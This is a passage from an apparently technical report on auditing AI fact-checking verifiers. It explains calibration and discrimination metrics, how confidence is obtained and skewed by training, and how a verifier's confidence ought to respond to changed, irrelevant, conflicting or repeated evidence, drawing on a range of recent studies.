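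Xu planned a review to check the label "conflicting", but only the practice stage took place. Two reviewers judged the same 20 claims under a written set of rules and chose the same label for only 10. One reviewer kept "conflicting" for three claims and the other kept it for two, with no claims in common. Xu also judged that 9 of the 20 claims were too vague to have a definite truth value. Four gave no date, four used words such as "unfair" without a standard, and one depended on an open-ended set of future experiments. Twenty claims are too few to estimate how often the label is wrong, but the results show that careful readers can disagree about it.

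Part of the disagreement is over what the label means. Xu's prompt applies "conflicting" to claims that are literally true but leave out important context. ClaimCheck's prompt limits the label to cases where reputable sources contradict each other irreconcilably on the main point, and excludes cases where most of the evidence points one way. By ClaimCheck's standard, "refuted" could be the right verdict on face masks and hypoxia. Hypoxia is a lack of oxygen, so a warning about raised carbon dioxide in some patients hardly supports the claim. Even under AVeriTeC's broader definition, an annotator could reasonably have chosen "refuted".

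This ambiguity may also explain some of the very low scores on the label in other studies. Pavlíček and colleagues report that their four single verifiers got between 0 and 7 of 45 conflicting claims right, and that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either of the two labels other than "supported" and "refuted". Usmanova and colleagues found that models answered "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC, which they attribute to ambiguity added by the four-label scheme.

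The results on recognizing conflicts depend less on the labels. If a verifier reports that the evidence is materially two-sided but returns "refuted" under a prompt that calls for "conflicting", its answers are inconsistent, and an auditor can measure this without human labels. To measure the override rate itself, the auditor should have several people apply the prompt's definition to each claim, and report the rate separately for the claims they agree on. Where they still disagree after discussion, there may be no single correct label, and the share of people choosing each label is a better standard than a majority vote.

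## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Readers can use a confidence level to judge how likely a verdict is to be right, which requires calibration. Editors can also use it to decide which verdicts a person should check, which requires only discrimination. A verifier can do well on one and badly on the other, so an auditor needs to measure both.

### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose a verifier returns n verdicts. Let c be its confidence in a verdict, and let z be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

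- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The auditor sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence and computes Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (c − z)² over all the verdicts.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a random right verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half: P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong).
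- **The risk-coverage curve** shows what happens if the verifier commits itself only on its most confident verdicts. For the top k verdicts, coverage is k / n and risk is the number of errors among them divided by k. The area under this curve (AURC) averages the risk over all values of k.

Lower is better for all of these except AUROC. The table compares three invented verifiers, each of which gets 80 of 100 verdicts right.

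| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every verdict | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 for every verdict | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.96 for 50 verdicts (48 right), 0.64 for 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.1344 | 0.75 |

The Brier score in the top row is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. Lowering every confidence to 0.80 removes the calibration error, but an editor still has no reason to check one verdict before another. With the verifier in the bottom row, an editor could choose to accept only the 50 high-confidence verdicts. Coverage would be 50%, and the error rate among accepted verdicts would fall from 20% to 4%.

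A program can therefore have a low ECE without reading the claims or the evidence. For example, one that answers "refuted" to every AVeriTeC test claim with 62% confidence has an ECE of about zero, because about 62% of those claims are labelled "refuted".

The usual way to correct a calibration error is to use labeled verdicts to fit a curve that converts reported confidence into observed accuracy. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling adjusts a single number. Both normally leave the verdicts in the same order of confidence, so they can't improve discrimination. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Platt scaling cut Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on trivia questions from 0.046 to 0.013, while its AURC stayed at 0.523.

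### Where the number comes from

An auditor can get a confidence level in four main ways.

| Source | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Text output only | Almost nothing | Overconfidence |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider, or open weights | Almost nothing | Values so close to 1 that they don't vary |
| Agreement across repeated runs | Text output, with randomness on | One more run per sample | The model repeats the same mistake |
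| A separate trained predictor | Labeled verdicts, and sometimes the model's internal activity | Labeling and training, then little per claim | Poor results on new kinds of claims |

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so evaluators should report which one they tested.

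A model's stated confidence often depends only weakly on whether an answer is right. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five small open models rate their confidence in given answers. Correct answers scored only 0.056 higher on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they scored lower. Wording had a larger effect on trivia questions, where replacing a correct answer with its more standard form raised confidence by 0.114.

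Token probabilities depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and measured its probability after two prompts. After the bare question, the average probability was 0.149 and the AUROC was 0.568. After the prompt that originally produced the answer, these rose to 0.732 and 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. A threshold for accepting answers would also have to change with the prompt.

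If the verifier writes its reasons before its verdict, the probability of the verdict is often useless for measuring confidence, because the reasons have already determined the verdict. This happened with gpt-oss-120b in the tests on conflicting evidence. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdict in a fixed data format, at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999. As of March 2026, Claude models didn't provide token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models didn't provide them when reasoning was on.

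A model may put part of its probability on words that aren't allowed labels. To correct for this, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen label by the total for all the allowed labels. Across seven tasks, this raised the average AUROC of Google's small Gemma-3-4B from 0.538 to 0.748, but it made almost no difference for another open model, GLM-4-9B.

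Measuring agreement across runs needs no special access to the model, but it can take many times as much computation as a single verdict. It also measures how stable an answer is, which isn't the same as how likely it is to be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined models' answers to graduate-level science questions, with 50 samples per question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options, so auditors who use this method on a verifier should shuffle the order of the labels between runs.

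Using several models doesn't fully solve the problem, because GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* used disagreement between models and prompts in place of token probabilities, which the researchers hadn't saved. The paper warns that agreement on a label doesn't show that the evidence behind it is complete.

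All four sources can fail on the same claims. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on invented biographies in which surnames partly predicted facts such as birthplace. As this association grew stronger, confidence measures and predictors trained on the models' internal activity became worse at detecting false answers. In existing models, including GPT-5, stated confidence and agreement were higher when the things named in a question and its answer often appeared together in Wikipedia, even when the answer was wrong. A verifier is therefore likely to be overconfident about false claims that fit a familiar pattern.

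A separate predictor can learn from the verifier's actual errors. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes one that uses the judge's internal activity to estimate whether its verdict is right, which requires both open weights and labeled verdicts. A predictor can be well calibrated on average and still be far off for some groups of answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) looked at answers about computer security that a predictor had rated 70% to 80% likely to be right. The average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, but only 50.0% of the answers were right when it had, compared with 90.6% when it had not.

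Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups. When Fedorova and colleagues corrected a predictor for features of the reasoning as well as for topic, its Brier score was 4.5% to 15.0% lower than when they corrected for topic alone.

### VERDI: confidence from the written reasons

Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, built a predictor called VERDI that uses the reasons a verifier has already written. It therefore needs no extra call to the model, and it works without token probabilities. The verifier's prompt tells it to split a text into claims, check each one against the source, and then combine the results into a verdict. VERDI calculates three signals from this record:

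- **step-verdict alignment**, the share of steps with a conclusion that agree with the final verdict,
- **claim-level margin**, the share of sub-claims on the majority side, and
- **evidence grounding score**, the share of quoted text that actually appears in the source, weighted by length.

Suppose a verifier checks four sub-claims, finds three supported and one unsupported, and answers "supported". The first two signals are both 0.75. If the verifier quoted two passages of equal length and one isn't in the source, the third signal is 0.5. A logistic regression then combines these signals with the length of the reasons and counts of hedging words, negations and quotations. The regression needs labeled verdicts to learn how to weight each input.

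The table gives AUROC for token probabilities and for VERDI. SummEval is a set of news summaries to check against their articles.

| Verifier | SummEval: tokens | SummEval: VERDI | FEVER: tokens | FEVER: VERDI | SciFact: tokens | SciFact: VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 | 0.511 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 0.755 | – | 0.662 | – | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 | – | – |
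| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 | – | – |

An AUROC below 0.5 means a model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. All three Qwen models score below 0.5 on both datasets, although two of the FEVER scores are close enough to 0.5 that the difference could be chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to token probabilities, because VERDI used labels to learn whether each signal rises or falls with accuracy, while the token probabilities were scored without that adjustment. Reversing their score of 0.325 gives 0.675, which is higher than VERDI's 0.637 for the same model, and anyone with the labels needed to train VERDI could have discovered this. For GPT-4.1-mini, the reversed SummEval score would be 0.629, so VERDI still scores higher there, as it does on FEVER and SciFact.

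It is also unclear how much VERDI depends on contradictions in the reasoning. On FEVER with GPT-4.1-mini, counting negations such as "not" scored 0.718 by itself, nearly as much as the full method. In a separate comparison, step-verdict alignment alone scored only 0.529. Reasons for a "refuted" verdict naturally contain more negations, so part of VERDI's success may come from learning that one verdict is right more often than the other.

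VERDI did worse in several other tests. On an internal task about exaggerated promises, it scored 0.459, while asking the model for its confidence scored 0.735. After training on Indeed's own data, VERDI scored 0.517 on SummEval. Its 0.560 for Qwen3.5-27B on FEVER has an uncertainty of 0.19, so the result could easily be chance. In 59% of FEVER errors, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict. VERDI has little to detect when a verifier misreads a passage and then reasons consistently from its mistake.

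VERDI could still save checking time on familiar material. On three internal tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, reviewing 17% to 23% of the verdicts would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors, at the best threshold for each task. But all the tests used two labels, so they don't show whether VERDI can detect when a verifier picks one of the two but should have answered "not enough evidence".

### Combining certainty with consistency

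Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, combine token probabilities with a test of whether the model's explanations hold steady under opposite assumptions. Certainty is usually |P(true) − P(false)|, the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts. To measure consistency, they have the model explain the claim once on the assumption that it is true and again on the assumption that it is false. A small model then estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other, and

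consistency = 1 − average contradiction

For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer should name Canberra under both assumptions and so score high on consistency. But a model that hasn't learned it could also score high by giving two vague explanations, because they wouldn't contradict each other.

The tests covered five models and three datasets. The combined score had a lower ECE than stated confidence in all 15 cases (0.208 against 0.394 for GPT-4o-mini on HOVER, for example). But consistency alone had the lowest ECE in nine cases, the combined score in five and certainty in one. Adding certainty to consistency therefore made calibration worse more often than better, which undercuts the paper's claim that the combined score gives the lowest error in nearly all settings.

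The models judged these claims true or false without evidence, so the score estimates whether a model's memory is right. The researchers use it to decide when their system should search. A model that must judge a claim only from a passage could be rightly confident in its memory and still misread the passage.

### How training can produce overconfidence

Suppose that 70% of one kind of claim are supported and the verifier can't tell which ones. If it is trained to predict the labels, its loss is lowest when it gives "supported" a probability of 0.70. If it is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts, it gets the most reward by always answering "supported", which pushes that probability toward 1. This makes its verdicts more accurate than sampling them from the original probabilities would, but its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty.

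*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 while researchers trained it on math problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The model became more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers.

Xie and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B further on the same seven tasks. They also tried DPO, which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones.

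| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so this experiment is better evidence about whether further training can repair calibration than about whether reinforcement learning damages it. More GRPO slightly improved the model's ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays too high. Ordinary fine-tuning improved both measures much more.

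Fine-tuning also made the confidence levels usable for deciding when to search. In a system that looked up documents only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's search rate only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most of its confidence levels were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the rate from 1.6% to 83.5%.

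A reward can also depend on confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) argues that rewarding calibration alone may reduce accuracy, and derives conditions under which a reward encourages both. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a model that starts out nearly always stating the same confidence explores too few alternatives to learn from such a reward. Fine-tuning the model first to use a wider range of confidence levels improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

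### Scoring a verifier that abstains

Under selective prediction, where a verifier can decline to give a verdict, its accuracy on the verdicts it gives is easy to misread. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) built a system on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain" and tested it on 95 claims. It gave a verdict on 93.7% of them, and 97.8% of those verdicts were right. A simpler system that searched the web and always gave a verdict was right on 97.9% of all 95 claims.

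Yang's system gave 87 right verdicts and 2 wrong ones and abstained 6 times, while the simpler system gave 93 right and 2 wrong. Abstaining therefore didn't reduce the number of errors. Yang presents the abstentions as caution when evidence is weak, which could be valuable on harder claims but showed no benefit in this test.

The scoring also makes the system's confidence look worse than it was. Yang's ECE counts every "uncertain" as an error, and the Brier score treats it as a 50% probability that the claim is true. The system's Brier score was 0.0385, compared with 0.0213 for the simpler system. Without the six abstentions, the system's score would have been about 0.024. An auditor should report coverage (the share of claims that receive a verdict) together with the accuracy of those verdicts, and compare systems at the same coverage. "Not enough evidence" should be scored as a verdict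 if it is one of the correct labels, but counted as an abstention, which lowers coverage, if it only means that the verifier declines to answer.

### Choices that change the score

A two-label test usually leaves out the claims that the evidence doesn't settle. A test with only "supported" and "refuted" claims would have missed all the confident mistakes that the three-model panel made on conflicting evidence. With four labels, a verifier's preferred label can also have a probability of 0.30, which is impossible with two. Checking all four probabilities at once is difficult because bins that cover every combination soon have too few verdicts in them. *V-ECE* (2026) therefore replaces the bins with a trained classifier.

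Bins can distort the measurement of calibration even when each verdict has only one confidence level. Overconfident and underconfident verdicts can cancel out in bins that are too wide, while bins that are too narrow hold so few verdicts that chance looks like miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated verifier that reports 0.80 would show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.10 in a bin of 10 verdicts and 0.03 in a bin of 100. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) explains that bins can cover equal ranges of confidence or contain equal numbers of verdicts. Equal numbers work better when most confidence levels are near 1, because equal ranges would leave most bins almost empty.

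These details matter less with larger samples. In Kim and Kang's tests, which had 734 to 1,155 questions each, changing how they estimated ECE moved the difference between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the prompt moved it by 0.287.

Separate results for each verdict can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall score. Suppose a verifier always reports 0.80 confidence and is right on 95% of its "refuted" verdicts but only 65% of its "supported" ones. If it gives equal numbers of each, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although its confidence is 0.15 too low on "refuted" verdicts and 0.15 too high on "supported" ones. If 90% of its verdicts on another collection are "refuted" and the same rates hold, its accuracy rises to 92% and its ECE to 0.12. An auditor should report ECE for each verdict and use a test set with a realistic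 balance of labels.

Differences in accuracy distort comparisons of models' calibration. If two models always report 100% confidence, the more accurate one has the lower ECE and Brier score, even though neither expresses any doubt. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the questions. It also reweights one model's right and wrong answers to match the other's accuracy. With such controls, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two.

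Recalibration can fail for similar reasons. A curve that lowers 0.95 to 0.80 is correct for claims on which the verifier is right 80% of the time. On a new subject where the verifier is right only 65% of the time, the adjusted confidence is 0.15 too high. Kim and Kang found that a curve fitted under one prompt didn't carry over to another, even for the same answers. Fitting on similar material doesn't guarantee better calibration either. In Abbasli and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling raised GPT-4o's ECE on trivia questions from 0.090 to 0.232. An auditor should fit the curve on one set of labeled claims, test it on a separate set from the intended use, and repeat the test whenever the prompt, the model or the kind of claim changes.

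## Measuring whether confidence follows the strength of the evidence

A verifier can have zero calibration error even if its confidence doesn't depend on the evidence. This happens if it ignores its passages, gets 80% of its verdicts right from memory, and always reports 80% confidence. Replacing every passage with an unrelated article wouldn't change that confidence. A verifier that ignores its passages could also have a good AUROC. If it reported 96% confidence for facts it remembered well and 64% for facts it remembered poorly, it could rank its right verdicts above its wrong ones.

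An auditor can detect this only by changing the evidence and asking again, as in the earlier tests of verdicts. Confidence can reveal more than the label, because a verifier may keep answering "supported" while its confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.60.

### How confidence should respond

It is better to track the probability of one fixed label, such as "supported", through every version of the evidence than to track confidence in the verdict, because the verdict can change. If someone deletes the sentence about where Queen formed, a good verifier might switch from "supported" at 0.95 to "not enough evidence" at 0.95. Its confidence in the verdict would be the same, even though it responded perfectly to the deletion.

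| Change to the evidence | Probability of "supported" |
|---|---|
| The decisive sentence disappears | Falls |
| An irrelevant paragraph arrives | Stays the same |
| A second, independent source agrees | Rises |
| A second source agrees but drew partly on the first | Rises less |
| A second source copies the first | Stays the same |

In the first row, the probability should fall to a low level if the task is evidence-only, but only to the level that the verifier's memory justifies if the task is truth-seeking. For a truth-seeking task, the auditor therefore needs the confidence from the claim-only test for comparison. The last three rows apply mainly to truth-seeking tasks, since under rules like FEVER's one clear sentence is enough to settle the claim. These tests also need evidence that leaves real doubt, because a verifier that starts at 0.99 has almost no room to become more confident.

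### True, irrelevant and conflicting evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) took similar expectations from Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy that treats beliefs as probabilities. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E) > P(H), disconfirms it if P(H | E) < P(H), and is irrelevant if the two are equal. Stronger evidence should raise the probability more than weaker evidence does. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and math problems, using the explanation that came with each question as the true evidence. The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence and its accuracy on 200 science questions.

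| Evidence supplied | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| True | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| About half of the true sentences | 0.948 | 82.0% |
| True, plus contradictions of half its sentences | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Contradictions of every true sentence | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| An explanation from another question | 0.861 | 70.0% |

True evidence raised confidence for both models on all three sets of questions. Irrelevant evidence should not have changed it, but lowered it in five of the six cases, and here it lowered confidence slightly more than contradictory evidence did. Contradictions mixed in with true evidence had almost no effect. Verifiers were also highly confident on mixed evidence in the tests of unsettled claims.

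When Kim and colleagues gave models science questions with irrelevant text, the models' confidence moved further from its level without evidence if the text came from another science question than if it was a math solution. Retrieved passages usually share a topic with the claim, so an auditor should test with irrelevant text on the same subject.

These results are hard to interpret because the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. On math problems, contradictory evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model may have failed to respond to the disconfirming evidence, or it may have followed the false working to a false result, in which case its confidence in the original answer could have fallen sharply. Measuring confidence in one fixed label, as suggested above,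 avoids this problem.

The models also stated higher confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source instead of an anonymous post, or when it was more detailed. Both changes lowered their accuracy, even though every version contained the correct answer. More recent evidence and evidence from experiments raised both confidence and accuracy. Token probabilities did not rise with stronger evidence the way stated confidence did, so an auditor can't assume the two measures will respond alike.

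### Confidence when a search returns noise

A verifier that uses a search program usually receives good and bad passages together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a controlled test on two of them, each question came with a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful ones. Adding passages that were irrelevant, or that were on topic but didn't answer the question, raised the models' average confidence. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer barely changed average confidence but damaged calibration the most.

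Irrelevant text raised confidence in this study but mostly lowered it in the tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The studies used different models and also made different comparisons. In the earlier tests the model had only the irrelevant text, while here the irrelevant text accompanied a good passage and may have looked like further support. An auditor should test both arrangements, since a verifier could pass one and fail the other.

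Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to follow three rules:

- If any passage supports a wrong answer, answer from memory and report the confidence that memory justifies.
- If some passages are irrelevant, answer as though they weren't there.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

The models were trained on about 2,000 of their own responses, in which they judged each passage before answering. When a question had several responses, the researchers kept the one with confidence closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. Averaged over the four models, the calibration error fell from 0.405 to 0.296. In tests with five passages instead of the three used in training, it fell from 0.277 to 0.198.

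The second rule is right for any verifier. The other two make confidence depend on memory when the evidence conflicts or is insufficient. That suits question answering but would be a fault in an evidence-only task, where the verifier should answer "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On the claims covered by those two rules, a model that followed them perfectly would resemble the 80% verifier, because its confidence would be well calibrated but would not depend on the passages.

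### Comparing the size of an update with Bayes' theorem

Confidence can move in the right direction by the wrong amount. Bayes' theorem gives the right amount, and is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a verifier starts at even odds and the likelihood ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

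For most real passages, nobody knows the likelihood ratio. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoided this problem by taking every quantity from the model itself. In one of their items, a speaker is about to name a favorite author. They measured the probabilities the model gave to Shakespeare and to Jane Austen, with and without a remark that the speaker likes social observers. They also measured how likely the model thought an admirer of each author would be to make that remark. The ratio of these last two probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio, which implies how far the remark should shift its odds between the two authors.

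Across 6,460 such comparisons, the actual and implied changes (both in log odds) correlated at 0.48 to 0.74, and larger models generally did better. But the actual changes were too small. On average, they grew by only 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit of implied change, where perfect updating would give 1. At 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by four would multiply them by about two.

The shortfall may be partly an artifact, because noise in the implied changes would flatten the slope even for a model that updated correctly. Imran and colleagues also found a lower slope when the evidence sentences were very improbable, and they leave the cause open. All the models were untuned and had at most about 15 billion parameters, and the items covered subjects like literary taste. Consistency is also a weaker standard than correctness, since a model can misjudge how strong a piece of evidence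 is and still update exactly as that misjudgment implies.

### Three reports or one report three times

The right confidence is easy to calculate for repeated sources. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and each report about it is right with probability 0.65. One report in favor multiplies the odds by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.857, and gives a probability of 0.65. Three independent reports in favor multiply the odds by 1.857³, or about 6.4, and give a probability of about 0.865. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 0.65.

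Most real cases lie between these two. Three journalists may interview the same witness, and each may mishear something different. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases of this kind with exact answers. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, each with a belief about it. Each source issues three reports, any of which may garble the source's belief. By adjusting how often sources are wrong and how often reports are garbled, the researchers kept each report's reliability at 0.65 while varying the dependence between reports from one source, meaning the correlation between one report being right and another being right. The last column is calculated for one source whose three reports agree, starting from even odds.

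| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.000 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.688 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.000 | 0.650 |

Even moderate dependence between reports removes most of the value of repetition. When the dependence is 0.3, the second and third reports together add only about as much evidence as 0.7 of an independent report.

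The researchers gave 2,976 cases to four closed models, with 744 at each level of dependence. The prompt stated all the reliabilities and which reports shared a source. Without further guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but 3 of their 5,952 combined answers. In a smaller test, paraphrasing a report instead of copying it verbatim changed the same two models' answers by at most 0.0006.

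The researchers then added a common safeguard against double counting, telling the model to count only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol always followed this instruction. When the reports were independent, it made their answers worse, raising the average squared distance from the exact probability from almost zero to 0.044, which is equivalent to being off by 0.21 every time. For example, if all six independent reports favor a claim that started at even odds, the right probability is 0.976, but counting one report per source gives 0.775. When the reports were copies, the instruction made no difference to these two models because they had already discounted the copies correctly.

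Claude Haiku 5.5 had more room to improve, because on its own it gave three copies nearly as much weight as three independent reports. The instruction cut its average squared error on copies from 0.031 to 0.001 but tripled its error on independent reports, from 0.014 to 0.043. GPT-6 Luna tended to stay near the starting probability whatever the reports said. It matched the instructed answer in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, and in nearly all of those the instructed answer equaled the starting probability, yet its error fell. Checking whether a verifier obeys a counting rule therefore doesn't show whether its confidence has improved.

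Part of the damage came from this particular rule, which discards later reports that might contradict the first. Shao and colleagues calculate that when reports are independent, taking the majority view of each source would do less than half as much damage (0.019 against 0.045, averaged over all possible orders). They also tried a gentler note telling the models that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku with copies far less than the strict rule did.

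Opus and Sol's near-perfect scores show that they can do the arithmetic when the prompt supplies the numbers. When the researchers replaced the exact parameters with one of four verbal levels of dependence, the two models came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases. Missing that target isn't necessarily an error, since the models no longer had the information needed to calculate it. Even in this version, the prompt stated how dependent the sources were. Real passages don't, so a verifier also has to notice when two news stories rest on the same press release. *Whose Facts Win?* found that repeating a less credible source could reverse a model's preference, which suggests that repetition still sways some models when nobody labels it.

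The simplest audit gives the verifier the same claim with three different sets of evidence: one report, that report plus two reworded copies, and that report plus two others based on separate observations. If the verifier's confidence rises as much with the copies as with the separate observations, it is responding to the number of documents rather than the amount of evidence.

### Confidence in the evidence and in the answer

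A single confidence number can hide a weak link between the evidence and the verdict. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. The model correctly answered Kurosawa, but its reason was that he first won in 1980, while the dataset gives 1951. Earlier work on the same Japanese question set found right answers with wrong reasons in 31% of cases.

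Their method has the model write each fact as a subject, a relation and a value before it answers. They run it ten times and measure confidence in a fact as the share of runs that include it. Because one bad premise is enough to undermine an argument, they use the lowest confidence among the facts as the score for the evidence. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for detecting correct answers given on wrong grounds.

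| Model | Lowest confidence in a fact | Confidence in the answer | One confidence for all the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Confidence in the answer was little better than guessing for two of the models. That makes sense, because many different wrong dates for Kurosawa lead to the same right answer, so the answer stays the same while the date varies from run to run. The method fails when the model repeats the same wrong fact every time. Among 90 wrong facts that appeared in all ten runs, about half were numbers or dates close to the right one, such as 1873 for 1871, and in over a third the model confused similar people, places or companies.

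The models in this study recalled facts from memory and were given no passages, so the scores detect false grounds, not whether a verdict depends on its evidence. A verifier could use the same idea by reporting one confidence that the cited passage establishes the claim and another that the verdict is right. In a truth-seeking task, 0.30 for the first and 0.95 for the second would be a sign that the verdict rests mostly on memory. But a verifier that attaches citations after deciding might report 0.95 for both, so an auditor would still have to delete or edit the passage and check that the first number falls.

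### Stated confidence and internal uncertainty

Stated confidence can also be compared with the model's own uncertainty, as opposed to its accuracy or its evidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call agreement between the two "faithful calibration". (This is a different sense of "faithful" from the one that applies to citations and reasons.) They split a response into N assertions and compute

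agreement = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds, which another model rates from 0 to 1. Internal confidence is the share of 20 further responses that are consistent with the assertion. If a model writes "Queen formed in London" without hedging and 12 of the 20 further responses are consistent with that, decisiveness is 1 and internal confidence is 0.6, so the agreement between them is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6.

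This differs from calibration. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every run and states it without hedging has perfect agreement but very poor calibration.

The study covered 16 models and ten datasets, and gave each level of internal confidence equal weight when averaging agreement. A model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5 on this average. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.54, and most sounded certain almost all the time. With the best of four simple instructions for each dataset, they scored between 0.50 and 0.62. Two existing methods for improving calibration made agreement much worse. One, which has the model recall facts and reflect before answering, cut GPT-4o-mini's score on questions about obscure facts from 0.57 to 0.21. Liu and colleagues did better with longer instructions telling the model to reflect on its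 own certainty, which raised agreement by up to 61%.

Models trained to reason at length are harder to assess, partly because researchers disagree about what to count as internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured it in three ways on the same reasoning texts. One measure combines token probabilities with the model's internal activity, another uses token probabilities alone, and the third restarts the model partway through its reasoning to see whether it continues in the same way. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was more confident than QwQ-32B when measured by token probabilities alone (0.77 against 0.69), but less confident by the other two measures. The measure based on token probabilities alone must also be rescaled arbitrarily to fit between 0 and 1, and the agreement score depends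 on the rescaling chosen.

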